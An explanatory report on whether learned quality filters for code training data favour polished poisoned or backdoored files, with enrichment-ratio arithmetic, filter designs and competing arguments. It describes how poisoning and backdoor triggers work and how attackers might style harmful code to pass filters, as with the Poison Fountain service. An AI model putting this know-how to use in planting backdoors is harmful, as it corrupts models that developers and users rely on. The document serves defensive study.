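# Do learned quality filters for code training data favour clean-looking poisoned code?

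## How code reaches a training set and what poisoning means

Large language models learn to write software mainly from source code that other people have published. The companies and research groups that build these models collect billions of files, far more than anyone could read, and discard many of them automatically before training. Since 2023, some have also used a quality classifier, a small trained model that scores each file for quality or "educational value", and kept only the files with high scores.

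Anyone can publish code, including people who want to damage the models that will learn from it. If quality classifiers favour code that looks polished, they might keep tidy but harmful files more often than slightly messy code from honest programmers. Whether this happens is an open question. Most direct tests so far have been of prose filters or rule-based code filters, and results for one kind of filter don't necessarily apply to another.

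### One file's route to the training set

A Python file might start in a public repository, which is a project folder with its history of changes, usually on the hosting site GitHub. Before any model trains on it, the file has to get through a curation pipeline, the sequence of steps that turns raw files into a training set.

The first step is collecting code. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, an open dataset of public code, starts from 224 million GitHub repositories and 43.9 billion file entries. The dataset holds no content for 28.3 billion of those entries, because the file was binary, larger than 5 MB, or in a language the software could not identify. The collectors take one snapshot of each repository's main branch, so they can collect our file only if it is on that branch when they take the snapshot.

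Then someone has to check the licence. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) had no repository-level licence information for 96.93% of their repositories, so they ran a licence scanner over the files themselves. They kept files with a permissive licence (one that allows nearly any reuse) and files with no licence. The first version of the dataset had a stricter licence check, which accounted for most of the data removed. It cut the dataset from 28 terabytes to 3, according to ServiceNow's *BigCode collaboration introduces The Stack*.

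Programmers often copy each other's code, so the next step is deduplication. Exact copies are easy to find. The pipeline in *MidTool* (2026) computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint of its text, and drops repeats. Finding near-copies takes a technique called MinHash, which splits each file into overlapping runs of a few tokens (words or pieces of words) and condenses them into a signature. Comparing two files' signatures gives an estimate of how much their runs overlap. Hugging Face grouped files whose overlap was at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. From each group it kept the copy whose repository had the most stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), and used other criteria to break ties.

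Stars are an unusual signal because they come from other people, not from the text of the file. A few developers use them more directly. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), for example, discards files from repositories with fewer than 10 stars.

After that come the heuristic filters, fixed rules that keep or drop a file. Lozhkov and colleagues removed files with more than 100,000 lines, and, for most languages, files whose lines average over 100 characters or whose longest line exceeds 1,000. They also removed files in which letters make up less than a quarter of the characters, files full of encoded data, and files that carry a notice of automatic generation near the top. (That notice is a habit of build tools. A file from a language model has none unless somebody adds it.)

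Rules like these remove few ordinary Python files. The number of Python files fell only from 56.93 million to 56.19 million between the deduplicated archive and the training data for Lozhkov and colleagues' StarCoder2 model, while the number of HTML files fell from 90.23 million to 5.23 million.

The quality classifier removes much more data. The best-documented open example is Stack-Edu, a filtered version of the StarCoder2 data. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) briefly describes how it was made. A large language model, the annotator model, rated 500,000 code fragments from 0 to 5, and small classifiers for each programming language learned to imitate the ratings. Files that scored 3 or higher, the keep threshold, stayed in. According to the language statistics in *SmolLM2* (2025), this reduced Python from 50.6 billion tokens to 21.8 billion and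 C++ from 69.7 billion to 16.0 billion, but Java only from 45.6 billion to 42.1 billion.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the utility function, which scores data, from the selection mechanism, which uses those scores to decide what to include. The distinction is useful because developers use the same Stack-Edu scores in different ways. *IMU-1* (2026) kept only code scoring above 3.75 for the first stage of training and above 4.1 for the second. The *Olmo 3* (2025) team instead drew a weighted random sample from the top fifth of score buckets in each programming language.

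In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give counts at nearly every step from repositories to training data. They began with about 192 million repositories. Screening left 7.8 billion files, cleaning left 7.11 billion, and near-deduplication (with some delayed deletions) left 3.98 billion. They then applied learned selection in 11 languages, where about 12.23% of the files survived. Selecting for quality, in the sense of good presentation, removed little, since 92.26% of their Python data already met the quality threshold. Their main criterion was a separate classifier's estimate of how much algorithmic problem-solving a file contains. Learned filters can therefore select for different properties, and the same pipeline may be strict on one score and very lenient on another.

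### Poisoning, backdoors and the attacker

Data poisoning means placing documents, called poisoned documents, in training data to change a model's behaviour for the worse. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that big models tolerate a great deal of the random error found in any large dataset, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen error can produce specific mistakes.

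Attackers have different goals. Some want the model to suggest code with a security hole when a programmer asks for help with an everyday task, even if the programmer does nothing unusual.

A backdoor is narrower, because the trained model shows the unwanted behaviour only when its input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Otherwise the model behaves normally, so a developer's usual tests may find nothing wrong. Creating a backdoor can take only a small number of documents; *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 250 were enough. The triggered behaviour may itself be an insecure suggestion, so these two aims can overlap.

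Other people want the models to get worse at programming in general, which requires no trigger or particular target. Zhang and colleagues studied a live example, Poison Fountain, a web service that generates faulty code and prose for AI companies' crawlers (programs that download web pages in bulk) to collect.

Researchers differ on whether backdoors count as poisoning. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists "backdoor attack" and "poisoning attack" as separate classes, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat backdoors as a type of poisoning attack. The broader definition is more convenient here because a curation pipeline processes documents long before anyone knows what a model will do with them.

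The relevant attacker for this question can only publish files. Carlini and colleagues assume a similar attacker, a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" with no inside knowledge, and assume that the developers all behave honestly. Their attacker tampers with web pages that a dataset already lists. Publishing poisoned code is simpler because anyone can open a repository, and Zhang and colleagues mention a tool that automates uploading faulty code to GitHub.

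Such a person has no access to the training run, so they cannot edit the filters, change the annotator model's ratings or check whether their files got through. Employees and intruders on a developer's servers are a different problem. The outsider can still read whatever developers publish, and some publish a lot. Tu and colleagues, for example, released their classifiers along with their data.

### Readable, correct and safe

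It would be much less of a worry if good-looking code were reliably good code. Here is a harmless Python function that is not:

```python
def fahrenheit_to_celsius(degrees_f: float) -> float:
    """Convert a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius."""
    return degrees_f * 5 / 9 - 32
```

The function has a clear name, a comment explaining its purpose, type annotations and valid syntax. But it multiplies before subtracting, when it should subtract first, so every result is about 14.2 degrees too low. For the boiling point of water, 212 degrees Fahrenheit, it returns about 85.8 degrees Celsius instead of 100.

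The mistake does not affect how clean the function looks. A reader who knows the formula will spot it, and so will anyone who runs the function once and compares the result with a thermometer, but a rule about line length will not catch it. A quality classifier might in principle learn to detect such errors, but it would have to do so from the text alone, without running the code.

Code can also be correct without being safe. Suppose a program looks up a customer by pasting whatever the user typed straight into a database command. It returns the right record for every ordinary name, so it would pass a test suite made of ordinary names, but a hostile user can type something that the database will run as a new command. The temperature function, by contrast, is wrong but creates no security hole. And plenty of correct, safe code is very hard to read.

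Readability, correctness and safety each need a different check. A person or a classifier can judge readability by reading the code. Researchers usually check correctness with unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected answer. The benchmarks in *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) use this method. Checking safety means looking for what an adversary could make the code do, which tests of normal behaviour may miss.

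Curation pipelines mostly judge code by its text. Tu and colleagues state that their screening assesses "textual usability rather than compilation or semantic correctness". *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), the report on a model called Mify-Coder, describes one exception, a pipeline that parses code and runs some of it. That would catch code that crashes, but the temperature function runs without crashing.

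Clean-looking code is well formatted, commented and readable, whatever it does. Defective code reads normally but misuses an interface, refers to something that does not exist, or has broken logic. Code can easily be both. One Poison Fountain sample that Zhang and colleagues print is valid, tidy Swift (Apple's programming language) for saving a list, but its two branches are swapped, so it writes an empty value when there is a list and tries to write the list when there is none.

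### Pass rate and enrichment ratio

Whether a filter helps an attacker depends on how it treats poisoned documents compared with clean ones. The pass rate is the share of a given kind of document that a filter or a whole pipeline keeps. The enrichment ratio is the pass rate of poisoned documents divided by the pass rate of clean ones.

In a hypothetical collection of 1,000,000 files, 100 are poisoned. A filter keeps 20% of the clean files but 60% of the poisoned ones, because the poisoned files happen to look good.

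| | Before filtering | Pass rate | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean files | 999,900 | 20% | 199,980 |
| Poisoned files | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| All files | 1,000,000 | | 200,040 |
| Poisoned share | 0.01% | | 0.03% |

The filter has removed 40 poisoned files, but the poisoned share of the data has roughly tripled because the filter removed a larger fraction of the clean files. The enrichment ratio is the percentage of poisoned files kept divided by the percentage of clean files kept, which here is 60% / 20% = 3. Filtering multiplies the number of poisoned files per clean file by exactly this ratio, and when poison is rare, it multiplies the poisoned share by almost the same factor. A ratio of 1 leaves the poisoned share unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means the filter lowers it.

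Both numbers can matter. Filtering never adds a poisoned file, so even this filter helps if only the count matters. But developers often train on a fixed amount of text, and if they take it all from the filtered collection, they repeat its files more often. A model trained on a million files' worth of text from the filtered set in the table goes through the set about five times and sees a poisoned file about 300 times, compared with 100 times for the unfiltered million.

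The steps' ratios multiply if each one is measured on the files that passed the earlier steps. If a minimum star count let through poisoned files at a tenth of the rate of clean ones, and the classifier after it had a ratio of 3, the whole pipeline would have a ratio of 0.3. A classifier's preference for polished code is therefore not enough to establish whether the full pipeline favours poisoned files.

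The enrichment ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the pass rate of clean files, because no pass rate can exceed 100%. This limit is higher for stricter filters. About 92% of the data meets the Python quality threshold of Tu and colleagues, so that threshold alone could raise the poisoned share by a factor of at most 1.08. Stack-Edu's Python filter keeps about 43% of tokens, which puts the limit near 2.3. In the invented example, where 20% of clean files pass, the limit is 5.

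## How learned quality filters for code are built and what they reward

A quality classifier learns what counts as good code from labelled examples, and for most current filters a large language model did the labelling. Whether a filter favours clean-looking code therefore depends a lot on the instructions developers gave the large model, and on how well the smaller classifier learned to reproduce its labels.

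### The usual recipe

Most of these filters are built like Stack-Edu's. An annotator model rates a sample of files using a rubric, a written list of things that should raise or lower a file's score. The developers then train a small model to predict those ratings, use it to score the whole collection, and discard files that score below a set threshold.

The small model saves money. After deduplication, Tu and colleagues had about 575 million Python files. They paid for a large model to label the role of each file in a sample of 50,000, about one in 11,500, and their small classifiers classified the rest.

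Some developers train the classifier without ratings. They collect a reference set of documents they regard as good and use random documents from the crawl as examples of ordinary material. The classifier learns to tell the two groups apart, and a document's score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the reference set. No rubric defines "good", so any feature that happens to separate the two groups can raise a score.

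### Turning a file into a number

The cheaper kind of classifier uses fastText, a text-classification library that Facebook released in 2016. It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and for each n-gram, a short run of neighbouring words. To score a document, it looks up the vectors v₁ to vₙ for everything the document contains and averages them:

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

It then takes a weighted sum of the numbers in h and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

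p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the vectors, the weights w and the constant b until p is high for the good examples and low for the others. This is very fast, but averaging loses nearly all information about order. The broken temperature function from the previous section differs from the correct version only by a pair of brackets. Only a few of the averaged n-grams differ, so the two scores should be close.

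The other common design uses an encoder, a neural network that reads a whole passage and summarises it as a single vector E(x). A regression head, which can be as simple as another weighted sum, turns the vector into a score:

s = w · E(x) + b

Training minimises the average of (s − y)², where s is the filter's score and y is the annotator model's rating. An encoder takes order into account, so it could in principle learn to detect that a calculation runs in the wrong sequence. But training encourages this only if the annotator model gave such files lower ratings.

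Developers vary this design. For Stack-Edu, Hugging Face kept the encoder fixed and trained only the head. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-Coder* (2025) describes a much larger scorer, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model that the developers trained further along with its regression head.

Tu and colleagues run one general-purpose encoder over each file and feed the resulting 1,024 numbers to several small networks. Their quality network has a slightly unusual output. It estimates p₀, the chance that the annotator model would give the file a zero, and nine further probabilities q₁ to q₉. Each qⱼ is the chance that a file with a positive rating would score above j. The final score is

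s = (1 − p₀) × (1 + q₁ + q₂ + … + q₉)

If p₀ is 0.1 and the nine probabilities add up to 5, the file scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 out of 10. Treating zero separately makes sense because the rubric reserves it for files that are hardly programs, such as long lists of settings.

### Filters before 2025

Microsoft's phi-1, from 2023, made learned quality filters popular for code. *Arctic-SnowCoder* (Wei, Han and Samdani, 2024) describes phi-1's filter as a random forest (a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined) that picked out educational code using vectors computed by another code model.

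Two web-text datasets followed in 2024. FineWeb-Edu filtered pages with a simple regression on an encoder, trained on ratings of educational value from Meta's language model Llama 3 70B. DCLM used a fastText classifier trained with a reference set. *SmolLM2* compared identical models trained on each dataset and found that the choice of filter affected what the models were good at. The FineWeb-Edu model scored higher on MMLU, a test of exam questions (37.5 to 35.5), while the DCLM model scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (62.3 to 60.1).

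DeepSeek-Coder-V2, also from 2024, used fastText in several stages to find code-related web pages and good GitHub files. Wei and colleagues then compared several ways of building a code filter for their model, Arctic-SnowCoder. They thought that earlier work, phi-1 in particular, had put too much weight on educational value and produced models that did well mainly on textbook exercises. Phi-1.5, a successor to phi-1, scored higher than Arctic-SnowCoder on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming problems (31.7% against 28.0%), but lower on BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks (14.3% against 19.4%).

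### What the annotator models look for

Stack-Edu's rubric has five points, which the annotator model adds up. A program gets the first point for being valid code and the second for dealing with something practical, even if it has no comments. The third point, which brings a file up to the usual threshold, is for code that is suitable for teaching, introduces key programming concepts, is well structured and contains some comments. The fourth is for self-contained programs that resemble a school exercise or a tutorial. The fifth is for outstanding teaching material with step-by-step explanations.

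The rubric's only technical requirement is that the code be valid, so a program with a wrong formula or a security hole could receive all five points. An annotator model might still lower the score for an error it noticed, because incorrect code is poor teaching material, but its instructions don't include checking for errors.

ByteDance's rubric covers more of what programmers usually mean by quality. It has four headings:

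- Readability covers comments, descriptions of what functions do, consistent formatting and sensible names.
- Modularity means dividing a program into functions and classes that each do one coherent job.
- Clarity means little repetition, few leftover debugging statements and an obvious purpose for each block.
- Reusability covers complete, meaningful functionality that other projects could adopt, and the absence of syntax or logical errors.

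One of this rubric's 15 items mentions correctness. The annotator model has to judge it by reading the code, and its answer is combined with the others into a single score, where good marks on the other 14 items could outweigh it. ByteDance's developers clearly knew that tidy code can be wrong, because they print a well-documented Python function, meant to choose a message based on the temperature, with a branch that can never run because it requires the temperature to be below 0 and above 1 at the same time. They use the function to argue that a language model should do the judging because people relying on rules of thumb overlook such mistakes, but it would also have been a good test of their scorer.

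Tu and colleagues reuse ByteDance's rubric for their quality score, with a different annotator model. Their main criterion is algorithmic problem-solving. An annotator model assigns each sampled file a role, such as web service, test or algorithm, and language-specific rules check files with other roles for algorithmic code. A file counts as relevant if it has the algorithm role or if the rules detect any such code. The relevance classifier learns to predict this label from the file's vector and its path in the repository. A file can count as relevant even if its algorithm doesn't solve the intended problem.

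| Code filter | Source of the labels | What a high score is meant to indicate | Correctness | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-Edu | Llama 3 70B ratings | Useful for teaching, structured, commented | Valid code | Not mentioned |
| Seed-Coder | DeepSeek-V2-Chat ratings | Readable, modular, clear, reusable | No syntax or logical errors, judged by reading | Not mentioned |
| UltraData-Code, quality | gpt-oss-20b ratings | Same rubric as Seed-Coder | Same as Seed-Coder | Not mentioned |
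| UltraData-Code, relevance | Gemini 2.5 Flash roles, plus rules | Contains algorithmic problem-solving | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Arctic-SnowCoder | Reference set | Resembles the reference set | No rubric | No rubric |

None of the annotator models in the table runs the code it rates. ByteDance checks syntax with a parser, but as a separate step before scoring.

Other developers have adopted these rubrics or the classifiers trained on them. IMU-1 and Olmo 3 both use Stack-Edu scores, as the previous section described. Infosys used the Stack-Edu classifiers as one of several signals to sort code into high, medium and low quality for Mify-Coder, a model from December 2025. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* lists the others, which include the ratio of comments to code, the density of documentation, and a second model's assessment of readability, explainability and complexity.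 SwallowCode-v2, a Python dataset, and UltraData-Code, released in October 2026, both use ByteDance's rubric. If either rubric has a blind spot, several projects probably share it.

This section covers only developers who publish their methods. ByteDance's developers complained in 2025 that the makers of the leading proprietary models disclosed very little about their training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether those companies' filters work the same way.

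### How well the small models copy the ratings

The C++ classifier does not perfectly reproduce the ratings it was trained to copy. Hugging Face's *stack-edu-classifier-cpp*, the classifier's public description, reports 55% accuracy in predicting the exact rating. The filter depends only on whether a file is rated at least 3, which is easier to predict, and the classifier's F1 score for that decision is 0.66.

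F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of kept files that the classifier should have kept, and recall is the share of files it should have kept that it did keep. If both were 0.66, the annotator model would have rated about a third of the kept C++ files below 3, and the filter would have discarded about a third of the files rated 3 or higher.

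For the other languages, Hugging Face gives F1 scores of 0.5 to 0.8 at a threshold of 3, with Python, SQL, C and Rust at the top and HTML, TypeScript and C# at the bottom, while *SmolLM2* reports F1 above 0.7 for most languages. At a threshold of 2, most of the classifiers score between 0.8 and 0.9. They are better at identifying poor files than at distinguishing decent ones from excellent ones, which matters for projects such as IMU-1 that set the threshold near 4.

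Hugging Face also warns that the C++ classifier "might overfit to thoroughly commented code", meaning it may have learned to rate commented code higher than the annotator model would. The developers report no measurement of this effect. They add that the classifier reads at most 1,024 tokens, which may not be enough to judge a long file.

For *Seed-Coder*, ByteDance used DeepSeek-V2-Chat to rate 222,066 files in 21 languages from 0 to 10, then trained a scorer on these ratings. On 1,178 test files, the scorer's predictions were off by 0.91 points on average. The average error rose to 1.37 when each rating was given equal weight, regardless of how many files had received it. The scorer had particular trouble recognising files that should have received a zero.

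ByteDance also compared DeepSeek-V2-Chat with two other annotator models, one of them GPT-4 Turbo, and found that all three gave similar scores. This agreement suggests that random error is small, but it is weaker evidence against bias, because three language models given the same instructions could easily favour the same kind of code.

These figures all measure agreement with an annotator model, not how often the kept code works. A classifier with a perfect F1 score would reproduce every rating, including any high rating the annotator model gave because it missed a flaw.

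### How strict the thresholds are

Stricter filters leave more room for enrichment, and developers have made very different choices.

ByteDance uses its scorer to drop only about the lowest-scoring 10% of files, which limits the enrichment ratio to about 1.1. Deduplication and syntax checks remove far more, about 98% of the raw data, before scoring begins. The quality threshold in UltraData-Code is about as lenient as ByteDance's.

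*SmolLM2* compared models trained on Stack-Edu data filtered at different thresholds. A threshold of 3 worked well for most languages, but Java did better with 2, which explains why filtering removed so little of the Java data. *SmolLM2* could not test Markdown this way, so it set the threshold at 3 after looking at examples. It dropped the HTML classifier because of its very poor performance.

In *Data Hound*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Annink (2025) ran the same classifiers on The Heap, a separate collection of public code. Average scores ranged from 1.84 for C to 2.42 for Swift, and very low or very high scores were rare. Python scores were roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 2.23 and a standard deviation of 0.53. That would put only about 7% of Python files at 3 or above, whereas Stack-Edu kept 43% of its Python tokens. The two percentages come from different collections,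 and one counts files while the other counts tokens, but rounding may also explain part of the gap. Hugging Face's example code rounds each score to the nearest whole number. If the team filtered on the rounded scores, a file would need a score of only 2.5 to be kept, and about 30% of The Heap's Python files would qualify.

Annink's example of high-scoring code is a short function that adds tax to a list of prices. It includes a full description of its inputs and output and an example of its use, and it scored 4.27. A fragment with no comments, several unused imports and a missing bracket scored 1.72. The two differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which feature the classifier responds to.

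Wei and colleagues filtered most strictly. They ranked the files in each language by score and took from the top until they had 12.5 billion of 400 billion tokens, about 3%. If files pass at the same rate as tokens, this filter can enrich poisoned files by a factor of at most about 32. An attacker who could reliably reach the top of such a ranking would benefit far more than one who got past ByteDance's scorer, which passes nearly every file.

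### Machine-written reference sets

When an annotator model rates real files, its preferences can influence the classifier only through the ratings. A reference set of machine-written text lets a language model influence the classifier more directly. The classifier is trained on the model's text labelled "good" and mostly human-written text labelled "ordinary", so it may learn to recognise patterns typical of the model's writing along with whatever makes that writing useful.

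The clearest example is a filter for web text. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) trained a fastText classifier on 200,000 good documents and 200,000 poor ones. Of the good documents, 95% came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles written by the language model Mixtral. The other 5% were real web pages that a larger Mixtral model had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. The poor documents were all real web pages rated 2 or less.

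Emami Gohari and colleagues combine that classifier with DCLM's classifier and with filters for readability and unusual text. The whole pipeline keeps about 10 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. DCLM's reference set is partly machine-written too. It consists of highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and of OpenHermes 2.5, a set of questions and answers described in its title as "synthetic data".

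The best evidence for code comes from Wei and colleagues, who trained four classifiers on top of the same encoder. They trained the first on Mixtral's ratings of 400,000 files for educational value, and the other three to distinguish reference sets from random files in the training collection. To compare the classifiers, they used each one to choose about 10 billion tokens of code and continued training the same base model on the selection. They then measured the share of programming problems each resulting model solved on HumanEval and MBPP, which have short, basic problems, and EvoEval, which has altered versions of existing ones.

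| Data for the extra training | HumanEval | MBPP | EvoEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 33.9 | 7.4 |
| Random code | 15.9 | 30.7 | 8.0 |
| Selected using Mixtral's educational ratings | 19.5 | 27.8 | 10.4 |
| Selected by similarity to highly rated files and instruction data | 21.3 | 37.3 | 10.4 |
| Selected by similarity to synthetic code files | 19.5 | 33.9 | 9.2 |
| Selected by similarity to synthetic code files and instruction data | 22.0 | 40.2 | 11.6 |

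Instruction data are pairs of programming requests and answers. Here they came from two collections, Magicoder and StarCoder2-Instruct. Magicoder's developers made its pairs by prompting a language model with snippets of public code.

The winning reference set, which Wei and colleagues used for their final model, consisted of 220,000 synthetic code files and 80,000 items of instruction data, so most or all of it was machine-written. They argue that good training data resembles the tasks on which the model will later be tested. They checked how well each classifier ranked benchmark solutions above random code, and compared that with the resulting models' benchmark results. On this account, the machine-written files helped because they look like answers to programming problems, not because a machine wrote them. But a classifier trained on such files cannot separate the two properties, and a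 developer who follows the benchmark scores has a good reason to choose it.

The classifier only selects from existing files, so the code it keeps is still mostly public code written by people, at least in collections that predate the spread of coding assistants. Measuring how strongly trained classifiers favour machine-written style in practice requires direct tests.

### What developers gain

The filters improve benchmark results. *SmolLM2* tests Stack-Edu by training a partly trained model on a further 200 billion tokens of code, once with the filter and once without. The filter raised the share of problems solved from 20.7% to 25.6% in Python, from 16.7% to 24.8% in C++, from 18.2% to 22.4% in JavaScript and from 17.6% to 22.7% in Java. The Python gain is about eight of HumanEval's 164 problems.

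Extra training can't explain Wei and colleagues' gains either, since training on random code made the base model slightly worse on two of the three tests. ByteDance supports its filter with training curves that compare filtered data with data that passed only minimal rules.

The largest recent gain comes from selecting for algorithms. In their 10-billion-token experiments, Tu and colleagues continued training a 1-billion-parameter model on Python code and averaged its scores on HumanEval, MBPP and expanded versions of both. The average was 25.22% with unselected code, 34.67% with Stack-Edu's Python files and 43.13% with UltraData-Code's selection. The gain on everyday programming could well be smaller, because these benchmarks consist of small, self-contained problems, much like the files that both filters prefer.

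OpenBMB's *UltraData-Code-L2-Classifier* is the public release of the classifiers behind that result. It gives each file a predicted role, a relevance score and a quality score, and users can change the thresholds. Another group can therefore reproduce the selection or adjust it without new annotation.

In the same experiments, ByteDance's quality score contributed little by itself. Selecting only by quality gave 24.03%, slightly worse than not selecting at all, while selecting only by relevance gave 37.14%. Adding the quality threshold to relevance made almost no difference, at 36.79%. The threshold helped a good deal once the developers had also removed generated and empty files, raising the result from 38.30% to 43.13%. It is unclear why a threshold that most files pass would matter so much in one combination and not in the other, and repeated runs would show how much of the difference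 is chance. If the pattern holds, developers could get most of the benefit by choosing files for what they compute and giving little weight to how well they are presented.

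## Three views on whether the filters help an attacker

Quality classifiers score code without running it, so their effect on harmful files isn't obvious. They might favour well-presented poison over ordinary human code, which would give an enrichment ratio above 1. Poison that works tends to look odd, so they might instead act as an unintended barrier, which would give a ratio below 1. Or they might pass poison about as often as clean files of the same kind, which would give a ratio close to 1.

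Hardly anyone has argued for these views specifically in relation to learned code filters. Most of the arguments are about web text or filtering in general, and applying them to code requires a further inference.

### A live dispute

People who discuss poisoning tools disagree about this too. Zhang and colleagues examined Reddit threads about tools that feed faulty text or code to crawlers, or trap them in endless mazes of generated pages. They found 43 threads with testable claims about the tools' output. In 11 of them, people asserted that the output passes the filters on training data, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. In four threads, people doubted that the output reaches training data at all, and in one, someone claimed that it does.

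The doubters include opponents of AI. In anti-AI communities, 46.1% of threads announcing a tool's release also contained scepticism, though some of these tools protect images. On the forum devoted to Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty code and prose for crawlers, 39.5% of threads included a claim that it works and 16.3% included scepticism. The service's developer wrote more than half of the posts there, which may explain some of the optimism.

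The news site Futurism suggested that Poison Fountain could in theory cause the AI industry serious trouble at a large enough scale. It also repeated a claim, made by a source to the technology site The Register, that the project's members work for major American AI companies. If so, they might know how their employers filter data, but the claim rests on that one source.

The thread count is only a measure of opinion. It also doesn't separate rule-based filters from learned ones, or code from text.

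### The case that filters give an advantage

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, make this case for web text. They found that rewriting ordinary web pages in the style of Wikipedia raised their scores from educational classifiers, and they warn that malicious actors could exploit this to get past filtering and "promote their agenda". They point out that developers heavily filter the examples for later training stages and sometimes check them by hand, but that the first stage uses too much data for anyone to verify it all.

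For code, the argument needs four premises:

1. An annotator model's ratings depend partly on how code looks, whatever the code does.
2. The quality classifier learns this preference from the ratings.
3. An attacker can make a harmful file look good at little cost and without making it less harmful.
4. Honest programmers mostly don't write to please a classifier, so a lot of their code scores lower.

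If all four are true, a polished harmful file is more likely to pass the filter than an average clean file, so filtering raises the share of poisoned files in the training data.

There is some direct evidence that language models judge code by its appearance. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested whether models could tell if programs were correct. Changes to details such as variable names and comments, which had no effect on what the code did, could make a model accept a faulty program it had previously rejected. Every model tested was susceptible, in all five programming languages. There is even less reason to expect Stack-Edu's annotator model to look past appearances, because nobody asked it to check for errors.

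Still, rating educational value is a different task from judging correctness. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also cautions that studies of bias in code judges often cover only one type of bias or one task, and that their findings are hard to compare because their methods differ.

The small classifier might even exaggerate the annotator model's taste, as Hugging Face suspects its C++ classifier does with comments. Classifiers trained on a reference set have no annotator's ratings to copy, but they can acquire a similar preference in another way. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind would give document x the score

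s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

Here p_ref(x) is the probability of the document under the distribution of the reference set, and p_crawl(x) is its probability under the distribution of the unfiltered collection. The ranking depends only on the ratio p_ref(x)/p_crawl(x). Suppose annotated tutorials make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the unfiltered collection, while short utility scripts make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the collection. If the classifier can tell only which of these types a file belongs to, a tutorial scores about 0.95 and a script about 0.67, even though scripts are five times as common in the reference set. A file scores highest when its style is much rarer in the unfiltered collection than in the reference set. If careful presentation is such a style, an attacker can raise a poisoned file's score by presenting it carefully, and this helps more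 when fewer ordinary files are carefully presented.

Nait Saada and colleagues studied web text and concluded that the "quality" these classifiers measure is closely related to similarity of style or subject.

A strict keep threshold makes any such preference matter more. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English language models, illustrates this with test questions that have leaked into web text. If a filter keeps only the top-scoring 5% of documents and a leaked question reliably scores in that range, the question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data, the maximum possible at that threshold. *Gaperon* predicts this effect for DCLM's classifier but found little of it with its own. Whether an attacker has an advantage to exploit may therefore depend on how the classifier was trained.

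### The case that filters are a barrier

People who think the filters are a barrier would deny that an attacker can make poisoned code look clean without making it less effective. A poisoned document has to change what a model does, and this limits how it can look. For example, a backdoor's trigger has to be rare in normal use, so an attacker may have to put something unusual in the files. A document designed purely for its effect on training may be unreadable.

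*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example. Its method is meant to let the owner of a text dataset find out whether somebody has trained a model on it. The method teaches the model a secret response to a secret prompt, although the pair never appears in the training data. An optimisation program searches for text that changes the model during training in nearly the same way as the pair would. The text did not have to make sense, and the search produced a jumble of words and fragments, all of which a quality classifier rated as low quality.

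The barrier view also depends on filters being good at catching such material. Research on web text by Nait Saada and colleagues supports this. They found that classifiers help mainly by removing poor documents, and that the remaining documents don't necessarily resemble the reference set. Most of the Stack-Edu classifiers also perform best when they only have to recognise poor files. A filter like this could stop a lot of poison even though its developers only wanted better benchmark results.

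There is a hint that natural-looking poison is weaker. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for poisoned text and found that the most natural one had almost no effect on the larger models after further training on chat and safety examples. Before that training, though, all three had worked about equally well.

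Bouaziz and colleagues caution that they did not try to make the poison inconspicuous, and they expect that further development could make it harder to detect. Strange documents also won't necessarily score badly. When text is unlike anything in either the reference set or the unfiltered collection, both probabilities in the formula above are tiny, so their ratio is hard to estimate.

A bigger problem for the barrier view is that harmful code can look ordinary. The unsafe database lookup described earlier does, because honest programmers make the same mistake. The barrier argument is strongest for computer-optimised text and backdoors with unnatural triggers, and applies much less to everyday security holes or defective code.

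### The case that filters are indifferent

Suppose a poisoned file and a clean file have the same format, subject and style, and differ only in whether the code works. A classifier that cannot judge correctness has no basis for scoring them differently, so it should pass both kinds equally often. This argument doesn't assume that attackers write tidier code than other people or that their files look odd.

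Two sets of measurements fit this view best. Graf and colleagues found that simulated poisoned comments on web pages survived filtering about as often as natural comments. Zhang and colleagues found much the same for Poison Fountain's code in a rule-based pipeline, and concluded that such pipelines check a document's format but not its content.

Neither group tested a learned code filter, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that filters treat all input alike. They think each side of the Reddit dispute is probably right about part of the tools' output. They also report that learned text classifiers scored some generated prose higher than genuine prose, which fits the advantage view better.

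The web comments are also an imperfect guide to code because a commenter writes only part of the page. Graf and colleagues' poison averaged 37.5 words, which would make up 5% of a 750-word page. Their quality filter, a fastText classifier, averages over the whole document, so a short comment would usually change the score very little. Someone who publishes a poisoned repository can write every line of every file, in which case the score depends entirely on the attacker's text.

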